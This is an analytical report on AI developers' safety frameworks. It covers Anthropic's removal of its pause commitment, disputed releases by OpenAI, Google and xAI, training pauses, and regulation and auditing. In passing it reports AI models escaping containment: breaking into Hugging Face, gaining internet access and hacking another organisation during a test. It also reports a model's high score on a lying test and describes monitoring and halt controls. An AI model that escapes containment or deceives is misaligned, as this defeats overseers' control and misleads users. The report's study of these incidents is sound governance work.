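The first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it.

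Anthropic also kept the right to change the policy. When it announced the policy, in a text reposted as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it called the commitments its "current best guess". The board would have to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company.

In October 2024 Anthropic retained the commitment but widened the exception. It could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also urge the US government to regulate. The general promise stayed in the policy for another sixteen months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable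 of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

| Version | Date | Position on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Implied pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same commitment, with a wider exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | General commitment unchanged |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment; delays promised in two situations that depend on competitors |
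| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No announced change on pausing; changes to thresholds, reports and oversight |

Anthropic described the addition in version 3.1 as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no specific commitment applies. It could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

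### Promises that depend on rivals

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first promise applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has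 strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for changing the policy. It would have had to invoke an exception to the old policy before going ahead in such a race, but the new policy contains no general promise that it would have to set aside.

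Under a third commitment, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### Goals, reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry much of what it used to require of itself. For example, it recommends that a model that could automate AI research have security strong enough to protect its weights from hackers working for a state, roughly equal to Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. Anthropic says it cannot commit to such measures on its own, but it promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

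It also promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system for getting past Anthropic's own safeguards that would find at least as much as all the outsiders paid to report weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

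Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why the company is going ahead. These reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain because no other leading developer explains such decisions in a structured way.

A Risk Report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic and its trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Since version 3.2, the trustees have also been able to request a review, and they must approve the reviewers.

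Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a review of one of its risk reports and let METR publish its disagreement, which counts against Meyer and Rowan's prediction about inspection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

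### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

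The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

These reasons support a collective action argument that if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

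Williams and Freund report a further reason for the removal: the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

The difficulty of testing is a good reason to redefine a threshold, but not to remove the commitment to pause when a model crosses it. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could just as reasonably conclude that it should pause earlier. Of Anthropic's reasons, only the argument about competitors leads directly to dropping the pause.

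### What the announcement left out

The announcement does not contain the word "pause". Someone who read only the announcement would have learned that Anthropic was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", but would have had to work out which promise Anthropic had dropped. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was more direct in a personal post the same day. According to Williams and Freund, he called the move away from implied commitments to pause the "biggest change" in the new version.

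In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to recording in the changelog how each new version of the policy differs from the last. But the changelog entry for version 3.0 only describes the document as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, whereas the entry for version 2.0 described eleven changes individually. Version 3.0's high silent revision rate is partly explained by this lack of detail. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text, but suggest that the company may no longer have thought these risks likely to be catastrophic.

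The announcement of version 3.0 discusses uncertainty about biology at length but does not mention a change to the policy on automated AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote on its policy updates page that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this capability out (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

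The timing suggests that the old rule was about to require more of Anthropic. However, Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, although the rule did not yet require them, and the new Risk Reports contain much of the same material. Anthropic may have been replacing a trigger it considered meaningless with regular reporting.

Anthropic's later accounts of changes to the policy were more complete. It published redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3, and its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on changes since the previous report.

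### Whether the promise had been binding

Some critics objected more to what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old policy than to the new one. One commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens, and had told the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Another commenter wrote that people had chosen careers based on the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted such promises from any AI company.

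Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. His earlier writing had presented such policies as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. He was surprised that critics offered so few specific examples of who had promised what. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

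The critics answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In their view, whether Anthropic would pause had always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. A commenter on the 2023 announcement had made much the same complaint long before version 3.0, arguing that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

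Karnofsky has the better case on the wording, since the exception was there from the start and had been broad since 2024, but the critics are more convincing on how Anthropic presented the commitment. The account of a dozen conversations is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with what Karnofsky conceded. Anthropic, or at least some of its staff, seems to have gained trust from a firmer promise than the one in the document. This resembles Brunsson's separation of talk from decisions, although staff who sincerely believed in the policy could have said the same things without intending to mislead.

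Williams and Freund had a poor first impression of the revision but came to view it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke its exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because invoking the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

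### The dispute with the Defense Department

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon, according to a news report reposted on the blog The Greek Courier (2026). The two sides were in dispute over Anthropic's usage policy, which bars customers from using its model Claude for mass surveillance or for developing weapons that operate without human oversight.

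The meeting cannot have prompted the revision. At least one goal in the new roadmap dates from 19 February, five days before the meeting, and Anthropic could hardly have drafted a new system of reports and reviews in a few days. However, the dispute had started before the meeting, so it could still have influenced the revision.

The revision is unlikely to be connected to the dispute with the Defense Department, because that dispute concerned the usage policy, which version 3.0 treats as a separate document. Anthropic might have hoped that a softer safety policy would improve its standing in Washington more generally. But neither the announcement nor the policy mentions the Defense Department, and only the timing connects the two events.

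### Which explanation fits

Anthropic gave politics as one of its reasons, complaining that the government had failed to regulate its competitors. It did not cite political pressure to abandon its safety work. A company trying to placate a hostile administration would probably not criticise the "anti-regulatory political climate" in the same announcement. If Congress had required every developer to meet the same standard, Anthropic would have lost its main argument for dropping the promise. In that sense American politics contributed to the decision, though in a different way from the campaign against diversity programmes.

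Karnofsky's account poses a problem for this argument. In another copy of his post, he recalls hoping that voluntary policies would become a minimum standard for regulation if governments took AI risk seriously. If governments did not, he thought, such policies "might be the best we could get". By that reasoning, weak political support makes a voluntary promise more important.

Recoupling by lowering the policy to match practice fits an earlier revision better than this one. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic then closed this small gap between policy and practice partly by weakening the policy, extending the deadline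 to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

Anthropic is not known to have broken its commitment to pause, so when it removed the commitment in February 2026, it had no known gap between promise and practice to close. It may have acted before such a gap could open. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and by then it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached one of the old thresholds.

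Learning from experience explains the clearer definitions and the new reports, and Anthropic could name the tests that had fallen short of its expectations. But learning should lead a company to tighten some rules and loosen others, and Zhu judged that nearly all of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments weakened them.

Competition best explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause itself. Anthropic gave it as the reason, and both of its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic was responding to a race it expected, not to a particular competitor that had overtaken it with poor safeguards, which weakens this explanation. A company that simply wanted more freedom could have given the same reason.

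### A delay that no promise required

In November 2026 Anthropic did much of what its old commitment had described. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had caused it.

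The delay shows that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after removing the promise, but not that it would have kept the promise, since the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei had called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so here too the statement came before the action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

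It is uncertain how much the delay harms Anthropic. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have approved of the caution, or they may have been reacting to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

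Amodei's proposals for legislation give some support to the competition explanation. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. One would expect this difference from a company that would accept stricter limits if its competitors had to as well, although proposing a law is easier than complying with it.

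A law that bound every developer would be a better test. If competition was the real reason for the removal, Anthropic should then be willing to restore a firm commitment to pause. If it mainly wanted to avoid a rule that was about to constrain it, it would probably find a new objection. Better ways to measure dangerous abilities would help to check the learning explanation, since a company that dropped its rules because it could not measure the danger should reinstate them once it can.

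Anthropic's internal drafts of version 3.0 would show when it decided to drop the pause, and whether staff were discussing competitors, test results or the government at the time. Its forecasts from early 2026 would show whether managers expected a model to cross the old research threshold within months. If they did, and worried about what the old policy would then require, there would be a much stronger case that Anthropic recoupled its policy and practice by lowering the promise.

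## Whether AI developers' practice matches their published text

Outsiders can see very little of an AI company's safety work, so there is less evidence about practice than about published text. Researchers have had the same difficulty in other industries, but in a few they could measure what companies did without relying on what the companies said. Their results give a rough idea of when a voluntary code changes behaviour.

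### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year, and a decade later the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

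King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry, using the reports that American factories must file on the toxic chemicals they release. The data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch would normally emit, and tracked how far each company's plants were above or below that figure.

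Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members did not clean up faster than other companies. In some models they cleaned up more slowly. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safest conclusion is that the code did not noticeably reduce its members' emissions.

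After 1990, companies that had not joined the code began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. If so, membership worked rather like the unused incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied, which made further reform less likely.

The American nuclear industry had more success with a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and it had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

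Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Developers wrote the first AI safety frameworks without much threat of punishment but also without a regulator watching, so the frameworks met only one of these conditions.

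### What outsiders can measure

King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The same is probably true of AI safety, judging by a comparison with emissions and hiring.

| | Toxic emissions | Hiring | AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of data | Each plant, by law | Workers' online profiles | The developer |
| Common unit | Pounds, weighted by toxicity | Share of new hires | None, since developers design their own tests |
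| Comparison group | Plants outside the code | Companies without a pledge | A handful of rivals |
| What stays hidden | Misreporting, some accidents | Shortlists and interviews | Effort spent on tests, unreleased models, security |

Factories can misreport their emissions, and estimates of ethnicity based on names are often wrong, but a researcher with data on thousands of factories or millions of CVs can tolerate a good deal of error. With only twelve AI developers and no common unit of measurement, one misleading report could change the result.

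The behaviour of released models is the main exception. Anyone with access can test whether a model lies or gives dangerous advice, even if the developer would prefer they didn't. Such tests show how well that model's safeguards work, but not how long the developer tested it or what its staff are running internally.

### Scores on the White House commitments

The most systematic check on AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, which eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to misuse its models. A company scored a point only if its own publications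 up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed in about 76% of cases, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score across the sixteen companies was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but several companies earned those points because they made no models that generate either.

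A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company kept its word. It may still have done so, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and revealing how a company protects its model weights could help thieves. But companies have no such reason to keep quiet about rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because the rewards only work if outsiders know about them. Every company scored the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to promote the models.

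Some of the scores reflect how much a company publishes more than how carefully it behaves, and a large AI company with a communications department can produce evidence that a small one cannot. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places with an average of 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. King and Lenox found no such advantage for companies that had joined the chemical industry's code, but they measured pollution rather than documents.

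Even so, the scoring sometimes looked beyond the documents. To score the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did; OpenAI did not. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described how it was meeting its voluntary commitments and listed its preparedness, alignment and platform safety teams. That list could not have shown whether the teams had adequate resources or real authority. The year before, OpenAI had disbanded the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power.

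The evidence behind the scores dates from before Trump's return to office, when the government that had asked for the commitments was still in power. Even then, companies were leaving many of them undocumented, and perhaps unfulfilled. No comparable scores exist for 2025 or 2026, so the study cannot show whether the change of government made things worse.

### Interviews with ethics workers

Staff can describe practices that documents leave out. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They tested for decoupling directly and found that policies, practices and outcomes were loosely connected. The research dates from around 2022, before any developer had a frontier safety framework, and it concerned matters such as fairness and privacy.

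Hardly anyone at these companies opposed ethics work. Colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But the companies rewarded teams for launching products, so a concern that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Managers judged staff by numbers, and harm that had not happened was hard to measure. Constant reorganisation broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to get things done. People who insisted on raising a problem put their careers at some risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

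This looks more like the "muddling through" that Crilly and his colleagues found at multinational companies than deliberate pretence. It also helps explain the many reorganisations whose effect on safety work is unclear. A company that breaks up a team may weaken the team's work without meaning to, because the specialists have to start again with new colleagues.

Ali and colleagues' sample was small and may have been unrepresentative. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unhappier or less afraid than those who refused. The participants' employers had at least about 6,000 staff, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. A company whose staff joined because they worry about catastrophe may treat safety teams better, though it also has to launch products.

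### Three disputed releases

Since 2025, outsiders have accused several developers of breaking specific rules in their safety frameworks. Gallagher collected these cases for the Midas Project, which campaigns for companies to keep such promises. The selection is therefore one-sided, but it includes enough detail for readers to judge each case.

The most disputed case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The dispute is about whether that rating alone required OpenAI to implement safeguards against misalignment.

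Critics argued that the High rating alone triggered the requirement, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous if it acts against its instructions. On their reading, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without meeting its own standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex met only one of the two conditions.

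OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot carry out a long plan is less likely to do much damage by itself. But OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If so, it assumed that the model did not meet the second half of the condition without being able to check. A cautious company would have assumed that the model did meet it until it had a test. The critics therefore have the stronger case, even if OpenAI is right about what it meant.

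OpenAI disclosed the problem, but not prominently. In the introduction to the model's safety report, the company wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", and it did not concede until page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Everyone who settled the question worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees both.

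Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then said that it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may well have done the tests, but the public had the model for a week before Google published the results.

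xAI's rule was precise enough to leave little room for interpretation. A week after it adopted the 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. With the removal of the limit in June 2026, this became the clearest example among AI developers of recoupling by lowering the policy. It's also the case in which outsiders could most easily catch the company, which gives other developers a reason not to publish numbers.

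Three disputes, or even a dozen, cannot show how often developers break their rules, because watchdogs report the breaches they find and nobody has counted the releases for which a developer followed every step.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, though it had no legal obligation to. Decoupling theory predicts that when concern revives, safety language returns before safety practice, so new promises should have come before the interruptions.

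| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped models in its research clusters that could run code or use online tools | |
| 7 August | Began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned run on hold, after a two-week pause in some training | A promise to revise its framework |
| 1 September | | Astra's rating as Critical for cyberattacks |
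| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Guidelines for safety cases, 28 September |
| 18 November | | Rules for research, staff use and release |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things out and receives rewards for success. OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously monitored only the training and internal use it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety.

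The second pause followed a smaller failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August OpenAI had announced more controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, but by 20 September they either did not yet cover this model or had failed. OpenAI had said in August that it was still moving work into the new system, so this was not exactly a broken promise. But a reader of the announcement would have expected better protection than the company had.

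OpenAI's new rules came later. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. It requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. That is a short time to turn an aspiration into a requirement, and the quality of the first safety cases will matter more than whether they exist.

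So practice mostly changed before the published text did, contrary to the prediction. However, older text seems to have mattered too. The 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI imposed some of its new rules once it suspected that Astra had reached that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* interpreted the slowdown as the framework taking effect, and noted that OpenAI had tightened controls in June when its models approached the top threshold for biology. This counts against the view that such frameworks exist only for show, but the evidence is weakened by the possibility that OpenAI might have done the same after the Hugging Face break-in without a framework.

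OpenAI's first framework might have been stricter with Astra than the second. Under the first, as OpenAI described it in February 2025, a model could stay in development only if it scored "high" or below after mitigation. Under the second, OpenAI assesses the model's ability separately from whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could perhaps have satisfied either rule by adding enough safeguards, but under the first it would have had to lower Astra's score before continuing development.

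By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Few people were better placed than Robinson to compare what OpenAI published with what it did, but calling the culture "broken" doesn't identify any rule that OpenAI broke. The two statements could also both be true if the company was improving from a poor start. His departure and Coxon's from Anthropic also removed the kind of insider who put the official policy into practice at the government agency Tilcsik studied.

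### Incidents and political pressure

Concern in Washington revived at almost the same time as the incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report dated 10 August on the congressman's website, describes security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and a growing effort in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company that feared such a bill might pause its training to show that the bill was unnecessary.

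The details suggest that the incidents, more than politics, prompted the changes. OpenAI says that it stopped the riskiest work immediately after the break-in, which would have left little time for political calculation. It stopped models that could run code or reach the internet, the abilities that had let them break into Hugging Face. It also gave safety and alignment research access to the new system first. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to impress Congress, it could have chosen something cheaper and easier to explain than changes that it said caused "great cost and delays".

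Politics may have had more influence on how much OpenAI announced than on its decision to pause. OpenAI could have paused in private, but it published its reasons and then asked for regulation. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the break-in to argue for stronger standards across the industry and for governments to test models before release. These proposals may be sincere, and they would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

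Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check whether the largest run stayed on hold or how often anyone stopped anything because of the 30-minute rule. The Next Web doubted that OpenAI would stay cautious under commercial pressure, but the second pause, a month later, suggests that it did for at least that long.

### What California and the EU require

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk before releasing a new frontier model. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also protects employees who report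 serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's code of practice relies more on private disclosure to regulators. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office their framework, a record of how and why they changed it, and a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. In many cases they must bring in independent evaluators, but not if they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and find nobody qualified. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

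Both regimes mainly target policy–practice decoupling. A developer that promised four weeks of testing, did four days and told Californians that it had followed its framework would risk a penalty. If it had first reduced the testing period in its framework to four days, and published a justification within the thirty days allowed, it would comply with the law. The justification does not have to identify every weakened promise, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted could continue.

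Neither regime guarantees that anyone will check whether developers follow their published text. California does not routinely inspect developers, and it lets them redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Both regimes let developers set most of their own thresholds. Gallagher points out that no independent body existed to resolve the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before release, although California's law was already in effect when the dispute arose.

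### What an audit could establish

Independent auditing is the usual proposal for closing this gap. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary code may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also says that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with helping to improve Responsible Care. Outside measurement may therefore have led to changes in the code, after the original version had failed to change its members' behaviour.

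AI safety auditors struggle to be both informed and independent, because they need access that only the developer can give, and a developer that chooses and pays its auditors can replace the strict ones. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic shows that a reviewer can keep some independence, but Anthropic had invited the review. Giving outsiders access also carries risks. According to the report on Lieu's website, a Meta model hacked into another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up its test wrongly.

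Suppose an auditor visits the imaginary company with the "Biosafety Promise". The auditor can most easily confirm that the outside biologists came for four weeks. Finding out whether their tests would catch a dangerous model is harder, but the auditor could secretly include a model already known to be dangerous among those tested and see whether it passes. No auditor can settle for everyone whether the threshold is low enough, because that is partly a judgement about how much risk society should accept.

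If auditors do only the easiest of these tasks, audits will encourage means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell expected this wherever outsiders can check compliance but not outcomes. An auditor of Responsible Care would have had to pass the company that saved office paper. Gallagher makes the same point about Anthropic's compliance framework. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it because the company wrote it to be easy to pass. Developers could also commission audits and ignore the findings. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that clients had not carried out some of their recommendations.

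Gallagher would have someone other than the companies set the standards. In American financial auditing, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments set the results they want and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define good standards now. This objection is stronger against detailed rules in a statute than against a specialist body that could revise its rules every few months. But accountants check quantities that companies already record in money, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon.

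### Whether liability makes promises weaker

Legal penalties may improve practice, but they can also lead a company to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with separate documents for regulators, both left something out of them. OpenAI omitted some of its internal practices. Gallagher describes Anthropic's document as significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. A lawyer would advise both companies to leave such things out even if they intended to keep every promise.

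California's $1 million penalty is too small to explain much caution. Anthropic was reportedly approaching roughly $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, and at that rate it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. Developers probably worry more about lawsuits from investors, particularly if their shares are publicly traded. Wells Fargo's shareholders sued when they learned that managers had evaded its rule on diverse interviews, and an AI developer's shareholders could do the same if it evaded a safety promise.

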